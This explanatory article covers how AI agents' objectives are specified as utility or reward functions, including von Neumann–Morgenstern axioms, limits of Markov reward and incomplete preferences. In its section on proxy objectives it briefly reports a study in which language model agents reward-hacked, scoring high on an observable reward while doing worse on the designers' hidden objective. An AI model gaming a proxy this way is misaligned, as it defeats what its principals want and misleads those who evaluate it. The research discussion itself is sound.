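# Specifying an AI agent's objective as a utility function over a model of the world

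## What it means to give an agent a utility function over a model

In decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number so that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected number. Economists and philosophers mostly use utility functions to describe preferences that people already have. Designers of artificial agents can instead write the function first, then build an agent that acts to maximise the function's expected value. The function is an attempt to put into numbers the wants of the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent has no direct access to the future, so it scores outcomes in a world model, which represents what exists and how likely each outcome is under each way of acting.

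Take a small task. A principal wants an agent to book a flight, and three are on sale.

| Flight | Price | Travel time | Refundable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 20 hours | yes | −1100 |
| B | $700 | 41 hours | no | −1315 |
| C | $850 | 26 hours | no | −1240 |

If the principal asks for the cheapest flight, the agent books B, which is $200 cheaper than A but takes 21 hours longer. Suppose the principal also cares about time and about being able to cancel, and would pay $15 to avoid an hour in transit and $100 for a refundable ticket. The score is then minus the price, minus $15 for each hour of travel, plus $100 if the ticket is refundable. The last column shows this score, and an agent that maximises it books A.

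### The parts of a specification

Behind the table are a set of outcomes, a world model, a function that scores outcomes and a rule for choosing.

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, as the model describes it. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines outcomes as "whatever the agent has preferences over" (9.1 Preferences and Utility). In the flight example, an outcome consists of three attributes (features the principal cares about), and two tickets that match on all three count as the same outcome even if one lands at the wrong airport. The model's level of detail also affects the scores. The table has no outcome for a cancelled trip, so the $100 for a refundable ticket has to account for that possibility. Counting only the fare, $100 is about right if the trip has an 11% chance of being cancelled, since 11% of $900 is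 roughly $100. A more detailed model would include the outcome "trip cancelled, fare returned", and the $100 would then have to be removed from the formula to avoid counting the refund twice.

An outcome can also be a whole history. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, defines utility on the full sequence of states the world passes through. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a function that depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that produced it. A principal who cares how the agent got the ticket, such as whether it used a stolen card, therefore needs a model that includes the method in the outcome.

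A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and the world model turns each policy into probabilities over outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sets this out step by step. At each moment, the world is in a state that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation, which is a noisy clue to the state, and acts, and then the world moves to a new state. The world model specifies how likely each observation is in each state, and how likely each next state is given the current state and the action. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of states, observations and actions, together with the policy's probability of taking each action, gives the probability of that complete sequence, called a trajectory.

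Such a model does not have to cover everything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes checking AI systems against formal safety specifications, says the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. For example, a travel-booking agent's model can leave out ocean currents but probably needs to include missed connections.

The utility function u then gives each outcome o a number, and the agent compares policies by their expected utility:

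EU(policy) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | policy) × u(o)

The rule for choosing is to take the policy for which this sum is highest.

This arrangement separates what the principal wants from how the world works, so the booking formula still applies if fares change tomorrow. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, count this separation as an advantage over other ways of specifying objectives, especially when the environment is complex or unknown. But the agent needs both the utility function and the model to be right. Levine gives the example of a drone that has the friendly goal of delivering pizza but sets it down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination.

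For the function to be well-defined, every outcome in the model must get exactly one score, and the agent must be able to compute that score from the model or at least estimate it. This is easy with three flights but harder when outcomes are histories of unknown length. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) encountered this difficulty in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* when they extended a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent to general utility functions. Some of that agent's hypotheses about the world predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, and it is unclear whether they describe the agent's death or only ignorance about what comes next.

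How a utility function scores interactions that end early can change which policy is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 2, but half the time the risky action ends the interaction before the agent receives the reward. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If steps that never happen count as 0, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If each missing step instead counts as 1, the lowest available reward, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. A specification that doesn't score unfinished histories can therefore leave the best policy undetermined.

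An agent may have no best policy even if its utility function gives every history a score. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once, at any step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring that histories have nearly the same score if they are identical for enough steps from the start.

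Computation is a bigger problem in practice. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and Levine notes that updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation, so real agents approximate. When a score depends on something the agent cannot see, the agent can average the score over the possibilities. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent infer a model from its history, score each hidden course of events that the model allows, and weight each score by the probability of that course of events.

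### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of outcomes is enough if the agent knows what each action leads to. If it doesn't, it needs numbers that represent how far apart the outcomes are. *Values*, a page on a wiki about the theory of agents, gives the example of an agent that can go left, where nothing changes, or right, where things may get better or worse. Knowing that good beats neutral and neutral beats bad is not enough for the agent to decide whether the chance of the good outcome is worth the risk of the bad one.

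Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure how far apart options are in someone's preferences by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4.

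Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this works for all outcomes at once. Their theorem has four axioms about preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes.

Completeness requires the agent to judge, for every pair of lotteries, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. Many philosophers doubt that an agent must do this to be rational.

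Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as B. The usual argument for it is the money pump. A traveller who preferred C to A, B to C and A to B would swap A for C, swap C for B, and then pay a little to get A back, ending with the original ticket and less money.

Under continuity, if A is better than C and C is better than B, some gamble between A and B is exactly as good as C. This means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be outweighed. People who reject risking their life for $10 tend to find this axiom unreasonable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

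Independence means that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with coin flips. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

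Independence is the axiom people most famously break. In a version of a problem the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer a sure $2400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2500 to a 34% chance of $2400. Removing a 66% chance of $2400 from both options in the first choice produces the second choice, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $2400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2400 as well. No utility function over the prizes yields both preferences, and people who hold them often stand by them on reflection. A principal with such preferences must either revise them or describe the outcomes in more detail, for instance by treating "nothing, when I could have had $2400 for sure" as a separate outcome.

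The theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected u is at least as high. The construction sets u to 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, those gambles can replace the outcomes inside any lottery without changing how good the lottery is. Every lottery is therefore as good as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best is the lottery's expected utility, and a higher chance is better.

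The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, however. Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 describe the same traveller, because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Any other change to the scale can alter some choices. The utilities of two people therefore have no common unit. The same numbers could describe someone who longs to visit Cardiff and someone who merely dislikes it less than the other two cities. If the principal is an organisation, it needs a further assumption before it can add up its members' utilities.

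If flight A has utility 1 and flight B has utility 0, flight C has utility of about 0.35, because C scores 75 points above B and A scores 215 points above B. If the scores really are the principal's utilities, the principal is indifferent between C for certain and a 35% chance of A, with B otherwise. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose A has sold out but a seat may open up, C is available only now, and B will still be available tomorrow. The agent should wait if its world model gives a chance above 35% of a seat on A, and otherwise book C.

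Squaring the rescaled scores would leave the ranking of the flights unchanged but move C to 0.12, so the agent would gamble on a 13% chance of a seat. The principal could approve the ranking and still get an agent far too willing to risk 41 hours in transit. The rate of $15 an hour came from trade-offs between outcomes that were certain, so only the principal's answers to questions about gambles can show whether it also captures their attitude to risk.

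In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given. A booking site doesn't list the odds of a seat opening up, so the agent has to supply its own. Leonard Savage extended the theory to this case in 1954. His axioms concern preferences over acts whose results depend on the unknown state of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can derive both a utility function and a single set of probabilities from them.

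### Utility and reward

Most work on training agents uses rewards. A reward function scores each step of an agent's behaviour, and the agent's total is the sum of those scores, usually with later ones discounted. A utility function scores the complete outcome. A single reward, like a single utility, has no meaning in isolation. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing until one says which preferences it helps to represent.

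A designer can turn any utility function over histories into rewards by setting the reward at each step to the change that step made in the utility of the history so far. However, Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward may require a memory of everything that has happened. Rewards that depend only on the latest step are more convenient but can express fewer objectives.

Discounting can also make the agent choose badly. Suppose the booking formula is turned into rewards, so that the agent receives minus the fare at purchase, plus $100 if the ticket is refundable, and then minus $15 for each hour of travel. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the utility, and the agent books A. If each hour of travel is discounted by 5% relative to the hour before, the later hours of a long journey hardly count. The totals become about −992 for A, −963 for B and −1071 for C, so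 the agent books B, the 41-hour flight.

In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts the agent during training. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that this signal shapes the agent's habits and that the trained agent need not come to value the signal itself. Levine agrees that agents often fail to adopt their training reward as their effective utility function, especially where deployment differs from training. So "giving an agent a utility function" can mean that the agent holds the function and consults it when choosing, as in the flight example, or that the designer uses the function to evaluate the agent from outside. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses the second meaning, under which some designs represent the function explicitly but none has to.

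### The intended objective and its proxy

The intended objective is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone has put it into words or numbers. The proxy objective is the function the agent is given. "Cheapest" was a proxy, and so is the three-part formula, since the principal presumably also cares about arriving in the right city. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the standard reason the two objectives differ, which is that the true function is too complex to write down exactly. The agent therefore optimises an approximation, which might come from a designer's formula or from people's choices between pairs of examples.

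A proxy can be useful even if it differs from the intended objective. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an early formal treatment, the designer aims to pick a proxy that makes the agent's behaviour score well by the true function in the setting the designer has in mind. Choosing the cheapest flight meets that aim when the cheapest flight is also quick. It fails when the options change so that the cheapest flight is slow, and the agent cannot tell from the proxy that they have changed. A proxy can also fail through reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intended objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports this behaviour on text versions of simple safety tasks. The agents earned high scores on the reward they could observe while doing worse on a hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted. Further training on the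 observed reward widened the gap.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight-booking game in which the intended objective is known exactly. One player received a secret scoring function with a weight for each of eight flight features, such as price and carrier. That player described the flight they wanted in ordinary language, and a second player, acting as the assistant, had to book it. Over 813 games, the players produced 2,568 messages. Some messages identified a single ticket by its price. Others tried to describe the player's preferences in full, naming airlines to avoid and listing price and stops as drawbacks, but even these didn't specify how much of one feature the player would trade for another. Unlike a real principal, these players could see their own weights on the screen.

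How far a principal can hand over a task in this way therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the function can exist, given that the principal's wishes may be incomplete, break the axioms, or concern things that no sum of rewards captures. The second is whether it can refer to the right things, given that the agent has only a model that it built from its observations and may later replace. The third is whether anyone can write the function down.

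## Which objectives a utility or reward function can express

If a utility function can assign any score to any whole history, every behaviour is optimal under some function. For example, an agent that always books the airline with the longest name is optimal under a function that gives 1 to every history in which each booking follows that rule and 0 to every other history. Saying that an agent maximises some utility function over histories therefore rules out no behaviour.

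Rewards for single steps can do nearly the same. If the goal is for the agent to take one fixed action in each state, a designer can assign a reward of +1 to that action and −1 to any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. But to write this reward, the designer must already have worked out what the agent should do in every state.

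To say which objectives a utility or reward function can express, we must first specify what the function may depend on and how much of the principal's ranking it must reproduce. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mostly require it to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. They reason that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training may produce.

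### Markov reward

Most reinforcement learning restricts itself to Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Rewards that depend on earlier history are harder to learn because there are so many possible histories.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey this way. They assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, a fixed start state and a fixed discount, and they consider three things a designer might mean by a task:

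- a set of acceptable policies, which should all tie for the highest expected total reward
- an order on policies, which may rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and may leave others out
- an order on trajectories of a fixed length, which can capture wishes such as reaching the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer point within twenty

An order can specify more than a goal does. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start, but an order can rank the two. However, Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

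A return trip is enough to show why. An agent books the outbound leg and then the return leg, each with airline X or airline Y, and the state records only which leg it is booking. The principal wants both legs on the same airline, so that one company has to sort out any problem, but doesn't mind which airline it is. Let the rewards be a for X and b for Y on the outbound leg, and c for X and d for Y on the return leg, after any discounting. The four policies then have these values:

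| | Return on X | Return on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound on X | a + c | a + d |
| Outbound on Y | b + c | b + d |

The two policies the principal wants add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two mixed ones:

V(X,X) + V(Y,Y) = V(X,Y) + V(Y,X)

If both good policies beat both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of the four rewards works, and any choice that makes both good policies optimal makes the bad ones optimal too. In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent must take different actions in the two states, and the same sum shows that no choice of the four rewards can express that requirement.

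Skalse and Abate show more generally that any Markov reward gives each state a list of permitted actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only permitted actions. To permit both X–X and Y–Y, the lists must allow both airlines on both legs, which also permits the mixed trips. For the same reason, a Markov reward can't express "always go in the same direction" on a grid if the state is only the agent's position. It also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, since a list that includes all three also permits playing rock every time.

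A reward function can easily express the return-trip objective if the state also records the agent's last action. "Booking the return after X" and "booking the return after Y" then become different states, and the designer can give a reward of 1 for choosing the matching airline in each. A larger problem is that the number of states grows quickly. With ten airlines, one return state becomes ten, and if an objective depends on the last five choices, each state may split into 100,000. The agent has to learn what to do in all of them, and the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. A state that records the entire past would cover every case, but then the designer can again reward whole histories, which can make any behaviour optimal.

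Abel and colleagues also describe a failure that a longer memory doesn't fix, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. For example, a principal might want an agent that would refuse to pay with a stolen card, even if it never encounters one. If no stolen card turns up, an agent that would refuse and an agent that would use one produce identical histories, so no score of histories can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such wishes by assuming that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories they produce. That assumption is reasonable if the principal cares only about results, but it doesn't cover a principal who also cares about the agent's character.

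### Testing whether a reward exists

For a given task and a known environment, Abel and colleagues show how to find a suitable reward or prove that there is none. The designer computes how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The frequencies don't depend on the rewards, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The designer then solves a linear program to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If the widest margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

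The program only has to compare a set of acceptable policies with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes the best policy, and at least one of the intermediate policies must be of this kind.

The method runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the input size. But the input includes the designer's list of policies, which can be enormous. With 20 states and three actions, about 3.5 billion policies choose one fixed action in each state. The method also needs rewards that can take any value. If the designer must choose rewards from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, the general problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

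The designer also has to know which environment the agent will work in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. But Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem when they claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. In an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any such set.

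To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures aren't confined to contrived cases, but it doesn't show how often a real principal would meet one, because random sets are a poor guide to what people want.

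Some failures disappear if the acceptable policies can have different scores. Suppose the principal wants at least one leg on airline X, perhaps to keep a frequent-flyer status. Making X–X, X–Y and Y–X equal forces a = b and c = d, which makes Y–Y equal to them too. But a reward of 1 for each leg on X gives the four trips scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable trips score higher than Y–Y. The agent will then favour X–X over the other two acceptable trips, a preference the principal didn't ask for.

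### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward can represent a principal's preferences over lotteries of histories if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

The fifth axiom concerns putting the same step t before two different continuations, A and B. It requires the difference in value between "t, then A" and "t, then B" to equal the difference between A and B multiplied by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The axiom can be stated in terms of gambles, without assuming any numbers for utility. If γ(t) is 1, for example, a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and B must be exactly as good as a fair coin toss between "t, then B" and A, so the principal doesn't care which continuation comes after t.

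The reward follows in a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. A history h differs in value from the empty history by u(h), so after t the difference must be γ(t) × u(h). Since t followed by nothing is worth r(t),

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Applying this rule along a history gives a discounted sum of rewards, where the discount can vary from step to step. The discount is therefore part of what the principal wants, and a designer who picks it for convenience may change the objective. If doing something once is worth 10 and doing it twice in a row is worth 19, the discount after that step is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from the principal's answers about single steps, steps done twice, and gambles over them, so a principal who satisfies the axioms never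 has to rank long histories.

In the return-trip example, the principal's preferences violate the fifth axiom. The principal prefers to return on X after flying out on X, but on Y after flying out on Y. Under the axiom, the outbound flight can only multiply the difference in value between the two returns by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the difference to zero but can't reverse it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved related results for agents that see the full state of the world. If the principal's ranking of what may happen next never depends on how the agent reached the current state, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Losing a passport on the first day of a trip, for example, might halve the value of every later day. A plain sum of rewards can't express that unless the state records the loss.

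Utility is a plain sum of rewards only if the principal's preferences satisfy a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past changes neither the order of the continuations nor the size of the differences between them. Bowling and colleagues show that additivity amounts to their fifth axiom with a factor of exactly 1. An even stronger axiom applies if only the start and end states matter. The utility of a history is then the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this fits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine.

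### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Axioms are hard to check against a real task. Skalse and Abate instead work out when a Markov reward can express each of three common kinds of objective.

The first kind combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the combined objective ranks policies the same way as a weighted sum of the rewards with fixed weights. Suppose an agent assigns ten repairs to two offices, and the principal judges a policy by the expected number of repairs at the office that does worse. Sending all ten repairs to either office scores 0. Choosing an office at random for each repair gives each office an expected five repairs, so it scores 5. With weights w and v, a weighted sum gives these three policies 10w, 10v and 5w + 5v. The last value is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights ranks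 the random policy above both of the others, as the principal does.

Whether a larger state would help depends on whether the principal cares about the expected number of repairs for each office or the number each actually gets. If the agent tosses one coin and sends all ten repairs to the winning office, each office's expected number is five, but one office will get none. A principal who judges expected numbers is as happy with this as with an even split. No utility function over histories can express that preference, because it ranks a lottery between two equally bad outcomes above either outcome, which violates the independence axiom. A principal who judges each history by the number of repairs the worse-off office gets gives the coin toss a score of 0. A utility function over histories can express that preference, and so can a Markov reward if the state includes a count of each office's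 repairs.

A Markov reward scores each step without memory of earlier ones, which limits the attitudes to risk it can express. Many principals would rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. For a single choice, a utility function can express this preference. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 1.66. For a long task, the equivalent would be a second Markov reward whose total is always the square root of the first reward's total. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists for any discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same way, one total must be a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant.

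Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has. An agent with nothing should take the certain 5, but an agent with 100 should gamble, because the square root of 105 is 10.25 and the gamble's average square root is 10.27. A reward that depends only on the current state can't encourage both choices unless the state includes the total so far. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same fix for a similar case. Skalse and Abate note that the obstacle can disappear in an environment where each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then already reveals the past.

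The remaining kind of objective, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back. In any one environment, a designer can find the states from which there is no way back and penalise them. But if a bridge closes, the list changes and the reward is out of date. No single reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Skalse and Abate argue that rewriting the reward for each one defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, where the agent is supposed to cope with environments that nobody has described to it.

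This objection is weaker against an agent with an explicit world model, because its utility function can take the model as an input and check whether a way back exists. But then the agent's wants are no longer separate from its beliefs. If the model wrongly includes a bridge, the agent misjudges both what will happen and how good it is.

An agent may still be able to learn to pursue an objective that Markov reward can't express. Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. They also sketch an algorithm for modal tasks in which the agent learns, alongside its main task, how well it could return to its starting state.

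### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho use the distinction between form and meaning in linguistics to describe what these results have in common. A reward function is the form of a goal, and the preferences over policies that it produces are the goal's meaning. Asking what reward functions can express is like asking which meanings a language's sentences can express.

Two different reward functions can express the same objective. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also sets a goal of beating the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for running slower, the best plan is to keep slowing down and improving again. If the penalty for slowing down equals the reward for the same improvement, this cycle earns nothing and the original objective is unchanged. The added goal then affects only how easy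 the task is to learn.

Designers can also use a richer form, such as temporal logic, to write conditions like "visit A, later visit B, and never enter C". A small automaton can track how much of the condition the agent has met so far and give rewards accordingly. This adds little memory, because the automaton stores only what the task needs, which for the return trip would be one airline. Markov reward remains the standard largely because it is easy to compute with. An agent can work out the value of a long plan one step at a time.

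### The argument from biological drives

Animals have to manage temperature, water, food and much else, and each has its own healthy level. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) use this to argue that a single reward can't capture the goals of living things.

Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that having many drives isn't enough to rule out a single reward function. One function can measure how far the whole body is from its healthy levels, and the agent can be rewarded for reducing that distance. If thirst matters more in the heat, the state can include the temperature. They argue instead that because bodily variables have lethal limits, a drive works more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to maximise.

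Suppose an animal gathers as much food as it can on average while keeping its chance of death at or below 10%. The forest yields 10 units with a 20% chance of death, the meadow yields 2 units with no risk, and staying in the burrow yields no food and carries no risk. The animal prefers the meadow because the forest is over the limit. But if each option is mixed equally with staying in the burrow, the forest mixture yields 5 units at a 10% risk, which is within the limit, and the meadow mixture yields only 1. The animal's preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom. Its best policy is to visit the forest half the time and the meadow the other half, which is better than either place alone, whereas under a single expected reward a mixture can never be better than both of its parts.

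The example works because the limit applies to a probability. A utility function can handle a lethal limit on body temperature by giving a very low score to every history in which the animal overheats. The animal would then accept a small risk of death for enough food, as people accept a small risk when they cross a street. To show that a scalar reward can't express an animal's goals, Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep their risk below a fixed limit rather than trading it against food. They also cite experiments in which agents with several competing "selves" did better than agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. These results are a reason to build agents with several learning signals, but they don't show that a single function can't express the goal.

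Hamidi and Deacon also argue that survival violates completeness, the axiom that requires a judgement on every pair of options. Their example is that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But evolution isn't an agent with preferences, and a pass-or-fail test of survival does rank every pair, because it ranks all survivors equally and above everything that doesn't survive. Completeness fails only if someone finds neither of two options better but doesn't consider them equally good.

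## Objectives that leave some outcomes unranked

A principal who states no preference between two outcomes may consider them equally good, may have a preference without knowing it yet, or may have no ranking of the two. Only the last case violates the completeness axiom.

Slightly improving one of two options shows whether they were equally good. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives two examples. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten $1 bills, will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If it doesn't, the egg and the album were not equally good, because otherwise the egg with a dollar, which is better than the egg alone, would also be better than the album.

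No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the album the same score as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, even though the egg with a dollar must score higher than the egg. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with pizza toppings.

Ignorance can produce the same answers, since an owner who has no idea what the egg is worth will also ignore an extra dollar. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, says a minority of philosophers think all hard choices come from ignorance. Wang disagrees, citing a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even a perfect forecast of both futures would not have made his choice easy. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, describes a case with nothing left to find out. A person tastes two teas, finds neither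 tastier, and still finds neither tastier when one improves slightly. This is convincing if people know their own tastes that precisely, but they may not.

A designer needs to distinguish ignorance about how two outcomes rank from the absence of any ranking, because more information can resolve the first but can't supply a ranking that doesn't exist. Choices alone don't show which case applies. As Wang points out, a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, or may have picked it arbitrarily.

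### Eckersley's argument against strict objective functions

Missing rankings would matter little if they arose only between eggs and albums. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that they also arise in high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument has four premises:

1. Some systems, such as those that allocate medical care or control weapons, must compare outcomes that differ in who lives and how well.
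2. An objective function in the strict sense ranks every pair of outcomes consistently.
3. No such ranking satisfies all of several conditions that people find compelling.
4. Nobody knows which condition to give up, and there is no political consensus on it.

Eckersley concludes that these systems should not have objective functions in the strict sense.

The third premise rests on theorems in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. The simplest one Eckersley presents comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and has four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

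- **Quality:** at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any three welfare levels, high, middle and low, and any population at the high level. There is some larger population at the low level such that putting everyone in both populations at the middle level would be at least as good as the unequal mixture.
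- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- **Dominance addition:** adding lives with positive welfare while making everyone else better off doesn't make a population worse.

Suppose a million people at welfare 100 satisfy the quality condition, and lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living. If the million rise to 101 and a crowd at 1 is added, dominance addition implies that the result is at least as good as the original population. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion implies that the same total number of people all at 2 would be at least as good as this mixture. Egalitarian dominance implies that the same number all at 3 would be better than all at 2. So the huge population at 3 is better than the original million. But the quality condition implies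 that the original million is at least as good as the huge population, which is a contradiction.

The contradiction depends on transitivity, not completeness, so an objective that leaves some pairs unranked still can't satisfy all four conditions. Eckersley instead weakens some conditions, so that the objective leaves a pair unranked where the original condition requires a ranking. At least two conditions must be weakened this way, because if three of the steps above hold in full, transitivity ranks the remaining pair in the direction opposite to the one the fourth condition requires.

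A designer could therefore keep a complete ranking by rejecting one condition outright. Some philosophers reject the quality condition and accept the "repugnant conclusion", that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a verdict into a system while people disagree about it. Eckersley's argument depends heavily on this judgement, because leaving some outcomes unranked also fails to deliver two of the verdicts people find compelling.

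The theorem also applies to fewer systems than the conclusion does. A hospital that schedules scans for its current patients mostly compares outcomes containing the same people, and the four conditions don't produce a contradiction in those comparisons. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites early impossibility results about fairness, but doesn't prove that they arise in general.

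Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people's choices doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Supervisors who find all four conditions compelling will contradict themselves in the same way when they compare pairs of outcomes.

### Partial orders and probabilities

Eckersley proposes two replacements for a strict objective function. The first is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Wang sketches a way to build such an order from several reward models that weigh the principal's aims slightly differently. The agent prefers one option to another only if every model scores it higher.

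In the flight example, suppose the principal considers any rate from $3 to $15 per hour of travel reasonable. Flight A beats flight B by 215 points at $15, but B beats A by 37 at $3, so the agent leaves them unranked. Taking $1 off the price of A leaves them still unranked, as the small-improvement test requires, but taking off $38 puts A ahead at every rate in that range.

A more common method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. It would keep a flight that is $1 cheaper but 30 hours longer than another, even though that flight is worse at every rate in the range. Wang's proposal handles such cases better, but Wang has not tested it. A principal who can't name an exact rate may also find it hard to name the exact ends of a range.

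Eckersley's other replacement is a probability distribution over complete rankings. The agent might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another, as if there were a correct ranking it didn't know. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. The correct ranking therefore has at least a 25% chance of violating at least one particular condition. For a cycle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

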